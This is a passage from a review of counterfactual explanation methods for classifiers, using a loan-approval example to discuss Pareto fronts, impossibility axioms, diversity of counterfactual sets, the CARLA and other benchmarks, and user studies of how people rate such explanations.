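The best-known method of this kind is MOC (Multi-Objective Counterfactuals), which the R package *counterfactuals* implements. MOC has four objectives: validity, closeness, sparsity and plausibility. It uses a genetic algorithm that favours candidates that no others dominate and, among those, the ones with few similar candidates. MOC measures similarity by both objective scores and feature values, so the final set covers a range of each. The user can weigh the objectives after seeing the available options.

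A Pareto front treats all its criteria as equally important, which causes trouble when one of them is essential. If validity is just another objective, the applicant's unchanged profile belongs on the front even though the bank refuses it, because no other candidate can be closer or change fewer features. Doyle-Finch and Freitas make this criticism using predictive models, where a tiny model with a large error can survive for many generations because no smaller model exists.

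They compared their priority-order method with MOC in 15 settings (three types of model on each of five datasets). Their method did clearly better on validity, which they regard as the most fundamental objective, and the two did about equally well on the other three objectives. They also extended the measure of validity to check that a counterfactual still works when someone exceeds the advice, for example by earning more than it recommends. This substantially increased the validity of their method's results and slightly increased that of MOC's.

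### When to apply the constraints

B's absence from the front matters because B is the only option for an applicant who can't reduce their debt, since A, C and D all require less debt. If the bank computes the front first and then removes the candidates that this applicant can't reach, nothing remains. If it removes those candidates first, B forms the front by itself. Dominance is relative to the chosen criteria, and neither criterion in the table accounts for what the applicant can do.

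de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, make the same point about plausibility. Finding the Pareto front among plausible candidates gives a different set from finding the front among all candidates and then deleting the implausible ones. Their method takes the first approach, with three costs to minimise: the average change, the largest change and the number of changes.

P2CE searches a grid of possible changes, one feature at a time. It abandons a line of search when an earlier candidate is at least as good on every cost, because further changes can only raise the costs. It continues past a valid candidate that an outlier detector rejects, since a larger change may lead back to realistic profiles. It also estimates the highest prediction that changing the remaining features could produce, and stops if that prediction would not make the candidate valid. Using an estimate lets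 the method work with any type of model, but the search could miss a valid candidate if the estimate is too low.

### Choosing one candidate from the front

A Pareto front can contain tens or hundreds of counterfactuals, too many for most applicants to compare. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) proposed selecting one with the ideal point method, and Stefanowski recommended it again in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). The ideal point is an imaginary candidate with the best value found for each criterion. The method puts the criteria on a common scale and selects the real candidate nearest to that point.

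In the loan example, the ideal point is 5 from the applicant and 1 from an approved customer. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 for the best value on the front to 1 for the worst:

| Candidate | Distance to the instance, rescaled | Distance to the nearest approved applicant, rescaled | Euclidean distance to the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1/3 | 4/7 | 0.66 |

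The method selects D. Nobody sets a weight, but the scale has the same effect as one. If the scale is set with B included, even though B could never win, the largest distance to the applicant becomes 10 instead of 8. C's distance to the ideal point then falls to 0.600 and D's to 0.605, so the method selects C instead of D.

Stępka and colleagues acknowledge part of this connection, showing that with Manhattan (L1) distance to the ideal point, their method is equivalent to summing the rescaled criteria with equal weights. In the loan example, rescaling over the front corresponds to setting μ to 3/7, and including B corresponds to setting it to 5/7.

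The full procedure runs nine existing methods, including DiCE, FACE and Growing Spheres, and pools their counterfactuals. It then removes the invalid and non-actionable ones before finding the Pareto front. For one 24-year-old in a census dataset, the methods produced 82 counterfactuals. Five were invalid, and another 18 were non-actionable because they changed race, sex or country of origin. Of the remaining 59, 13 were on the front.

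The ideal point method chose a counterfactual that changed only the person's capital gains, from 0 to 17,327. The actionability filter allowed this because it ruled out only changes to features that nobody should have to change. Few 24-year-olds could increase their capital gains that much, so a counterfactual that balances the criteria well may still be impractical.

The final selection used three criteria: closeness, average distance to neighbouring data points, and the share of those neighbours that the model classifies the same way as the counterfactual. Versions of the procedure had the best average rank across seven measures on all four datasets, although they rarely came first on any single measure. Two of the seven, coverage and actionability, are easier to satisfy with nine methods and a filter.

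The results also show a trade-off between criteria. On the census data, the Manhattan version's counterfactuals were about five times as far from the instance as those of CADEX, one of the nine methods. But the model gave 94% of their neighbours the same prediction as the counterfactual, compared with 17% for CADEX.

Stępka and colleagues simulated users with 136 combinations of weights on the three criteria to test whether the choices would suit people with different priorities. On the census data, about 85% of the combinations favoured their procedure over any single method. The simulation assumes that people care about these three criteria and add them up, but Stępka and colleagues left open whether people make such trade-offs. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* says that the framework fits the human perspective, but the experiments it refers to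 involved no human participants.

### Requirements that no method can guarantee together

The conflict between A and C depends on the data. If the bank had approved someone with exactly A's income and debt, A would be the best candidate on both criteria. Amgoud and Cooper study a different kind of conflict, between guarantees that no method can give for every classifier and every instance. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values and define nine axioms:

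| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every query gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the instance has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by every input with the same decision |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the listed values, and nothing else, always changes the decision, whatever the new values are |
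| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the instance lacks |
| Strong validity | Every input with the listed values gets a different decision |
| Weak validity | Putting the listed values into the instance changes its decision |

Feasibility here applies to explanations that cite a value the applicant already has, such as "if your debt had not been 20, the decision would have been different". It does not concern what a person can do. Sceptical validity is the test for such explanations, and this one fails because the bank would also refuse the applicant with a debt of 25. Strong and weak validity, introduced in the first section, usually apply to explanations that cite new values.

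Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible. Most of the reasons are visible in a very simple bank that records only whether income and debt are high or low, and approves only people with high income and low debt:

| Impossible combination | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Success, non-triviality, coreness | The refused applicants have no value in common |
| Success, feasibility, sceptical validity | In the original loan example, some changes to income, to debt or to both still lead to a refusal |
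| Success, novelty, strong validity | An applicant with high income and high debt needs low debt, but the bank refuses others with low debt if their income is low |
| Success, non-triviality, feasibility, novelty | The explanation would need values that the instance both has and lacks |
| Success, feasibility, weak validity | Putting an instance's own values back into it changes nothing |
| Success, non-triviality, equivalence, feasibility | One explanation would have to fit all refused applicants, who have no value in common |
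| Success, non-triviality, equivalence, novelty | Every value belongs to some refused applicant, so none is new to all of them |

Some of these conflicts follow directly from the definitions, while others require a choice between goals. For instance, a bank that wants to give every refused applicant the same explanation can't also promise each of them an explanation made up of new values. Apart from these seven combinations and a few logical dependencies, such as strong validity implying weak validity, any selection of the axioms can be satisfied by at least one method.

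Criteria that cannot be guaranteed together may still all hold in a particular case. For example, Candidate C, stated as "an income of 46 and a debt of 18", is both novel and strongly valid because it specifies every feature the bank uses.

The axioms lead to five types of explanation. Two cite values the instance has, and three cite values whose presence would change the decision. According to Amgoud and Cooper, almost all existing methods produce only one of these types, which consists of novel values that are weakly valid. The methods differ in how they rank such explanations, for example by distance or number of changes.

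The theorems therefore don't show that closeness must conflict with plausibility, or which should take priority. Amgoud and Cooper treat both as additional properties for choosing among explanations of the same type. They do connect actionability to the axioms, since requiring it can violate the success axiom, as it did for the applicant in an earlier section who could raise income by at most 5 and cut debt by at most 2.

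### Offering several counterfactuals

When nobody knows which trade-off the applicant would prefer, a method can offer several options and let the applicant choose. Laugel and colleagues favour this approach, partly because it seems unrealistic to expect one explanation to meet needs that the user hasn't stated. Karimi and colleagues also present diversity as a response to unknown preferences. The options have to differ enough to be worth comparing, so Laugel and colleagues extend the search from one counterfactual to a set of k:

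minimise agg( pen(e₁) + … + pen(eₖ), φ(div(e₁, …, eₖ)) ) over sets of k candidates in E

Here pen is the penalty for each candidate, and div measures how much the candidates differ. The function φ decreases as diversity rises, and agg combines the two parts. In DiCE's loss function, for example, agg is a weighted sum.

Suppose the bank wants to offer two of the candidates A, B and C. Let the penalty be the L1 distance to the applicant, let diversity be the L1 distance between the two candidates, and let ν be its weight:

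| Pair | Sum of distances to the instance | Distance between the candidates | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15 | 15 | 15 − 15ν |
| A and C | 13 | 9 | 13 − 9ν |
| B and C | 18 | 6 | 18 − 6ν |

A and C are the best pair when ν is below 1/3, and A and B are the best pair when it is above 1/3. B can therefore be useful in a set even though it is never the best single candidate. The applicant who can't reduce their debt could use the pair A and B, but not A and C. However, someone still has to choose ν, so the aggregation problem remains, but for sets instead of single candidates.

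Laugel and colleagues reviewed 33 methods that return several counterfactuals and found three kinds of diversity:

| Kind of diversity | Number of methods | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 24 | Where the counterfactuals lie among the possible inputs | DiCE rewards distance between them |
| Actions | 6 | Which features the person would change, or in which direction | LORE uses different leaves of a decision tree |
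| Criteria | 4 | The trade-off between criteria | *CARE* offers different points on the Pareto front |

The numbers add up to 34 because MOC counts under both feature values and criteria.

The line between feature values and actions isn't always obvious. Several methods that rerun the search and exclude earlier results appear under both headings in the review. Karimi and colleagues describe a difference that can justify this. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* prevents later results from changing features the same way earlier ones did, which leads to different actions. Another method excludes only a small region around each earlier result, so the next counterfactual may recommend the same action with slightly different numbers.

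The review's table marks 10 of the 33 methods as having no explicit mechanism for diversity, although its discussion describes two of these as having one. CERTIFAI, for example, relies mainly on the randomness of its search, which doesn't guarantee that the results will differ much. Asking for more counterfactuals can also make them more repetitive. Methods that take one counterfactual from each leaf of a decision tree can return no more than the number of leaves, but many others let the user request any number and return near-copies.

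### Which differences can the applicant see?

Laugel and colleagues argue that diversity helps people choose only if they can see how the options differ. An applicant comparing A with B can see that one involves paying off debt and the other involves earning more. When comparing A with C, the applicant sees different numbers but can't tell that C is much closer to a past approval.

For this reason, Laugel and colleagues question whether diversity in data-context criteria, such as density, is useful. They think diversity in user-context criteria or in actions is more useful, because they expect people to understand those differences directly. They see little value for applicants in diversity of feature values, the most common kind, except as a substitute for diversity in actions. Diversity of feature values may also help developers debug a model. They argue for these views but leave an empirical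 study for later.

The argument is right that bare feature values don't reveal density, but a bank could tell the applicant that it has approved several people with profiles like C and none with a profile like A. Laugel and colleagues allow for this when they say that the differences are invisible "without additional context", so their objection is partly about how banks present counterfactuals.

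User-context criteria aren't always visible either. Laugel and colleagues put causality in this class, but they warn in the same paper that users may not realize a weighted sum doesn't guarantee causality. An applicant who sees candidate B can't tell whether the method considered that a better-paid job might require a car loan.

A difference can also be visible without being useful. Incomes of 50 and 52 are visibly different, but an applicant who can't earn 50 can't earn 52. B is a useful alternative to A because someone who can't do one may be able to do the other. This is a better reason than visibility to prefer diversity in actions over diversity in feature values, since applicants can see both kinds.

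Finally, differences that applicants can't see may still affect them. An applicant who chose A because paying off debt seemed easiest could unknowingly be relying on a less reliable prediction from a sparse region of the data. The bank could set a minimum standard for data-context criteria and offer different actions among the candidates that meet it. If every option must be within 6 of an approved applicant, B, C and D remain, and the applicant can choose between earning more and a combination of extra income and less debt. But with a limit of 5, B is also excluded, and an applicant who can't reduce their debt has no option left.

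## What do benchmarks and user studies show about the criteria?

The loan example shows that criteria can conflict. Benchmarks measure how large the trade-offs are for real methods by running several of them on the same models and data. User studies test whether people value the explanations that score well.

### The 2022 survey's benchmark

The 2022 survey that sorted methods by search strategy also compared a dozen of them. The comparison used four tabular datasets, one on income, one on recidivism and two on credit, with a random forest and a neural network trained on each. Every method explained 100 test cases per model at its default settings, and the number of counterfactuals requested varied.

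Most of his measures follow directly from the criteria. He measured implausibility as the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest known case, and actionability as the share of counterfactuals that left a fixed list of features unchanged. He measured instability as the distance between the counterfactuals for an instance and those for its most similar neighbour with the same decision. For "discriminative power", he gave a simple classifier only the instance and its counterfactuals, and checked how well it could sort nearby real cases into the two classes.

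The first comparison covered seven methods, mostly from existing software libraries. Brute force tries values for a few features at a time. CBCE, a case-based method, looks for pairs of similar real cases with different predictions and copies the difference onto the instance. For example, if a refused customer and an approved one both earn 42 but owe 20 and 15 respectively, CBCE would give the loan applicant a debt of 15, which is candidate A.

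| Property | Methods that did best |
|---|---|
| Returning most of the counterfactuals requested | DiCE, CBCE, brute force |
| Closeness | Wachter and colleagues' method, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise |
| Sparsity | CEM, brute force |
| Plausibility | CEM, Wachter and colleagues' method, the prototype method |
| Actionability | Brute force, CBCE |
| Diversity | DiCE, CBCE |
| Discriminative power | DiCE, CBCE, brute force, CEML (an optimisation toolbox) |
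| Similar explanations for similar instances | CEML |

No method did best on everything. Only DiCE, CBCE and brute force returned at least 80% of the counterfactuals requested. The others often returned none. For one refused applicant in the German credit data, three of the methods found nothing, DiCE changed features that were supposed to stay fixed, and brute force returned the same counterfactual twice.

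The survey concludes that methods that select real cases or reuse real feature values offer the best trade-offs, though they don't excel on any one property. In the first comparison, CBCE was the only such method, and it was the least stable. A second comparison covered simpler methods the author programmed himself, including a nearest-neighbour search that returned nearly all the counterfactuals requested but was among the slowest. These results give modest support for a general recommendation, and the author describes the benchmark as a showcase, not as absolute truth.

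The plausibility result is also weaker than it looks, because the measure uses distance to neighbours without considering their class, so a candidate counterfactual can score well by resembling refused applicants. The two methods that did best on closeness were also among the top three on plausibility.

In the second comparison, discriminative power was between 0.54 and 0.65 for all but one method, where 0.5 is chance. A few counterfactuals therefore revealed little about the model's boundary between classes. When two methods were rerun with different distance functions, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance for numerical features made the counterfactuals more diverse but moved them further from the instance.

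### The CARLA benchmark

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) released a software library, *CARLA*, and used it to compare 11 methods on three datasets, covering income, recidivism and credit. For each dataset, they explained a neural network and a logistic regression. They left out causal methods because these usually require the true causal graph, which is rarely available.

Besides distance, success rate and running time, they measured three less familiar quantities:

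- Neighbour agreement (yNN) is the share of a counterfactual's five nearest data points that get the same prediction as the counterfactual.
- Redundancy is the number of changes that the method could have undone, one at a time, without losing the desired decision.
- Constraint violation counts changes to features that should stay fixed, such as age, sex and race.

Redundancy can overstate the number of unnecessary changes. Suppose a counterfactual changes the loan applicant's income to 50 and debt to 15, which gives a score of 20. Undoing either change alone leaves a score of 10, which is still enough for approval, so the redundancy is 2. But if both changes are undone, the applicant is refused.

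These are some of the results for the neural network on the income data:

| Method | Neighbour agreement | Redundancy | Violations | Success rate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ustun and colleagues' method, adapted | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 28% | 1.59 |
| CEM | 0.26 | 3.96 | 0.66 | 100% | 1.10 |
| DiCE | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Growing Spheres | 0.30 | 3.77 | 0.09 | 100% | 0.01 |
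| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.23 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 50% | 15.72 |
| FACE | 0.65 | 5.19 | 1.45 | 99% | 4.36 |
| CLUE | 0.82 | 8.05 | 1.28 | 100% | 2.70 |
| REVISE | 0.20 | 8.65 | 1.33 | 100% | 8.33 |

CLUE and REVISE both search the compressed representation of an autoencoder, which is meant to keep their results realistic. Pawelczyk and colleagues call these two methods and FACE dependence-based, because all three account for how features vary together. The other methods in the table treat features as independent.

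Again, no method was best overall. Among the methods that treat features as independent, CEM made the smallest total changes, Growing Spheres was the fastest, and DiCE and the method of Ustun and colleagues changed the fewest features. The Ustun method also had zero redundancy, but this is less impressive because it found a valid counterfactual in only 28% of cases. It works only for linear models, so Pawelczyk and colleagues applied it to a local linear approximation of the neural network.

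The methods' rankings also depended on the model. CLUE had far higher neighbour agreement than REVISE for the neural network, but lower agreement for logistic regression on the same data (0.33 versus 0.62).

Pawelczyk and colleagues take the higher average agreement of the dependence-based methods as a sign that these methods produce outliers less often. But the measure depends only on the neighbours' predictions, not on how far away the neighbours are. In the loan example, a candidate with an income of 5,000 would probably score a perfect 1, because its nearest customers, however distant, would all be approved. The score also depends on the share of favourable outcomes in the data. All the dependence-based methods scored at least 0.98 on the credit data, where 93% of people have the favourable outcome, compared with 24% in the income data.

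FACE, which returns real cases, changed an average of 1.45 features that should have stayed fixed. This limits the 2022 survey's recommendation of real cases, because a real person who got the desired decision may differ from the applicant in age, sex or race. The survey's nearest-neighbour method avoided such changes by restoring the fixed features and rechecking the prediction.

### Later comparisons

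*CEL*, the 2026 benchmark of 14 methods, criticises the CARLA library for leaving the choice of models, data preparation and constraints to its users. If two papers prepare their data differently, a difference in their methods' results may come from the preparation. *CEL* trains the same models for every method on five different splits of each dataset. It also covers regression, where a counterfactual has to raise a predicted number by a set amount, and methods that explain a whole group of people at once.

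Other recent results support the view that making counterfactuals more plausible often moves them farther from the original instance. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) presents a method whose counterfactuals were consistently farther from the instance than those of the other methods tested, but had the best or nearly best plausibility scores. On one dataset, their average L1 distance was 9.9, compared with 4.1 and 1.5 for two earlier methods. But the earlier methods produced valid counterfactuals for only 36% and 23% of instances, while the new one always succeeded, so some of the gap may come from harder instances that only the new method could explain.

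*PAR* (2026) reports the same tension across methods, except on one credit dataset, where its own method's counterfactuals were both more plausible and closer to the input than those of most alternatives. This comparison is flawed, though, because the paper scores its own method on features grouped into ranges and the others on the original features. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the density at any exact income is 0.01, while the probability of a range 10 wide is 0.1, so grouping alone can make the same profile look ten times as likely.

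*FlowCF* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring every method on the original features. It still averages distance and sparsity over valid counterfactuals only, as is common. A method that succeeds only for applicants close to approval would score well on both measures, so readers need to check the success rate first.

### When a measure favours the method that optimises it

A method that minimises a particular distance will usually do well when researchers evaluate it with that distance. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, provides a clear example with a method called CoDiCE. One version minimises the L1 distance. The other minimises diffusion distance, which treats two points as close if many short hops through the data connect them. On a diabetes dataset, the results were:

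| Method | Valid | Diffusion distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDiCE, diffusion version | 100% | 0.38 | 1.11 |
| CoDiCE, L1 version | 100% | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| FACE | 70% | 1.64 | 1.08 |
| DiCE | 54% | 1.62 | 1.10 |

Each version generally does best on the distance it is designed to minimise. The diffusion version has the best diffusion distance of all, but its L1 distance is slightly worse than that of FACE and DiCE. On a breast cancer dataset, however, the L1 version had a slightly lower diffusion distance than the diffusion version. Domnich acknowledges that the terms in the method's objective biased the choice of measures.

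In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski notes that papers introducing a method generally show that it beats earlier ones on selected measures. Optimisation methods often include those same measures in their loss functions, so a better score confirms that the optimisation works, but not that the measures capture what makes an explanation good.

The choice of a plausibility measure can introduce a similar bias. *CEL* justifies its choice of density model by citing the paper that introduced PPCEF. PPCEF, one of the 14 methods in the benchmark, generates its counterfactuals with a density model of the same general kind. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a high rank for PPCEF would be more convincing if it also held on a second measure that none of the methods optimises.

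### Criteria without an agreed measure

Sparsity is the easiest criterion to compare between papers because most of them measure it by counting changed features. Closeness is comparable only when papers use the same distance measure and scale, and papers measure plausibility in different ways, such as by likelihood or reconstruction error. Neither CARLA nor the 2022 survey measured causality.

A program can measure actionability by checking whether a counterfactual changes a forbidden feature, but the result depends on which features someone chose to forbid. The two benchmarks used different lists for the same income dataset. CARLA fixed age, sex and race, while the 2022 survey also fixed education, marital status, relationship and native country. A counterfactual that adds a degree would therefore pass in CARLA and fail in the survey.

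Both lists also apply to everyone in the dataset, so they measure only the weak form of actionability that needs no information about the user. Neither benchmark measures personalisation. The user-context criteria are therefore the least tested of Laugel and colleagues' three classes, although they most directly concern the people who receive the explanations.

### How many methods have researchers tested on people?

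The most detailed count is in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), the review of 100 methods mentioned earlier. The two general surveys of 2020 focused on the methods' technical features.

The review's figures for user testing differ because they count different things. Of 117 papers, 36 (31%) included a user study, but many of these studies compared counterfactuals in general with no explanation. Only 25 papers tested the method they proposed. The abstract says 21% of methods were user-tested, which matches 25 out of 117 papers, although 25 out of 100 methods would be 25%. Seven papers compared one method with another in a user study. Later authors sometimes confuse these figures. Domnich, for example, cites 7% as the share of papers with user studies.

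Keane and colleagues describe five deficits in how researchers evaluate counterfactual methods:

1. There are too few user studies, and many of those that exist have small samples or poor statistics.
2. Researchers define plausibility by intuition. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two rooms, but it makes no sense to a buyer.
3. Nobody has established how sparse an explanation should be. Some papers aim for one or two changed features, while others accept between 8 and 30.
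4. Only 22% of the methods come with results on coverage, which is roughly how often a method produces a good explanation across a set of representative cases.
5. Only 40% of the papers compare their method with any other, and this figure includes papers that test only variants of their own method.

In experiments by Förster and colleagues, people rated explanations with two or three changed features much more highly than those with one. A method that always looks for a single change may therefore produce explanations that people don't find detailed enough.

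Keane and colleagues also propose standard measures, including a relative distance, which divides the distance to the generated counterfactual by the distance to the nearest real case with a different prediction. In the loan example, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 46 and a debt of 17, which is 9 away from the instance. Candidate A scores 5/9, or 0.56, and C scores 8/9, or 0.89. A's lower score is better even though C is much more like a real approval, because the measure favors closeness and doesn't measure plausibility. Keane and colleagues say that user studies still have to test whether closer counterfactuals are better.

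### Is one counterfactual enough?

Laugel and colleagues recommend offering people several counterfactuals. Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, tested this in a laboratory with 109 people who knew little about AI or finance. They read about Swann, a fictional graphic designer whose loan application a model had rejected. Each participant saw one of three interfaces:

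- Interface A showed one counterfactual.
- Interface B showed 23 counterfactuals generated by DiCE, each changing at most two features.
- Interface C showed the same 23, with filters for comparing them and an expert's rating of how feasible each change was.

Participants answered seven questions about what the explanations meant and rated their satisfaction:

| Interface | Correct answers out of 7 | Satisfaction |
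|---|---|---|
| A | 4.16 | 2.1 |
| B | 5.14 | 2.5 |
| C | 5.00 | 2.9 |

In Bove's user study, understanding was significantly better with several counterfactuals than with one. Bove gives no standardised effect sizes, but the means and standard deviations imply moderately large improvements over a single counterfactual, about 0.7 standard deviations for several counterfactuals alone and about 0.6 for several with comparison tools. Satisfaction was significantly higher than with a single counterfactual only when the tools were included. When the two conditions with several counterfactuals were compared directly, the tools made no significant difference to satisfaction or to scores on a longer test of understanding.

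The written answers show some of the reasons. When shown one counterfactual, 21 of 35 participants added explanations based on their own beliefs, such as that Swann should open a savings account. Fifteen did so with interface B and 11 with interface C. Ten participants using C picked out the most feasible changes, compared with four using B.

Fifteen people who saw several counterfactuals thought they could combine changes from different ones. One suggested borrowing less, finding a new job and waiting ten years, even though each change came from a separate counterfactual. Most participants were dissatisfied whichever interface they used, and more of them complained of complexity when they saw 23 counterfactuals.

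The experiment supports offering more than one option, but 23 is far more than most applicants would want, and Bove suggests testing a smaller number. DiCE was also poorly suited to the random forest in the study, so some of its suggestions were unrealistic. Because the study varied the number of counterfactuals but not the kind of diversity, it can't show whether differences in actions help people more than differences in feature values.

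### What goes with satisfaction?

Researchers at the University of Tartu studied which qualities of an explanation are associated with overall satisfaction. They recruited 206 people online to rate 30 counterfactuals, based mostly on the output of DiCE and CoDiCE. Some were deliberately poor, with contradictory changes or missing steps. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.21 on a 1-to-6 scale.

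Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed the answers of the 196 people who passed the quality checks. They used linear regression to predict each satisfaction rating from the same person's ratings of seven qualities:

| Quality | What participants judged | Change in satisfaction per point |
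|---|---|---|
| Trust | The changes would bring about the outcome | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | The actions are practical, realistic and actionable | 0.36 |
| Completeness | The explanation is sufficient | 0.17 |
| Complexity | Too simple (−2) to too complex (2) | 0.08 |
| Consistency | The parts don't contradict each other | 0.07 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | The wording is clear | −0.07 |

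Together, the seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the remaining five explained 58%, and completeness became the strongest predictor. Trust, as the study defined it, is closest to validity, and feasibility is closest to actionability. The qualities that mattered most therefore have little to do with distance or the number of changes.

Each person gave all the ratings at the same time, and nearly all of them rose and fell together, so people may have formed one overall impression and applied it to every question. The coefficients therefore don't show how much satisfaction would rise if an explanation were made more feasible. The small coefficient for complexity is also hard to interpret. The ideal rating was 0, the middle of the scale, and satisfied people tended to give ratings near it. A straight line can't represent a preference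 for the middle, so the coefficient doesn't mean that people like complicated explanations.

Domnich and colleagues also found that people with machine-learning or medical experience rated the explanations differently (p = 0.030 and p = 0.016). But they tested six background characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. This is weak evidence that experts need different explanations, though the idea is plausible.

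### Do computed scores match people's ratings?

While the Tartu study compared ratings with other ratings, Liedeker and colleagues compared them with computed measures, including sparsity, closeness to the instance and distance to the training data. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

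Correlations between computed measures and ratings were generally weak and varied by dataset. Using more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. If this holds more widely, a method could rank higher on a benchmark without users noticing any improvement.

Each dataset contributed only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, so the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals also came from one method, the prototype search of Van Looveren and Klaise, which is designed to make every result both close and plausible. Their average quality ratings differed little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale. A set that included deliberately poor explanations, as the Tartu set did, might have produced stronger correlations.

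None of these user studies compares data-context with user-context criteria. Liedeker and colleagues computed several data-context measures but no user-context ones. The Tartu question about feasibility combined the two by asking whether actions were both realistic and actionable. Participants also had no personal stake in the cases they judged. They could say whether Swann's loan terms looked easy to change, but the loan was not theirs, and nobody could act on a counterfactual that changed a mushroom's smell.
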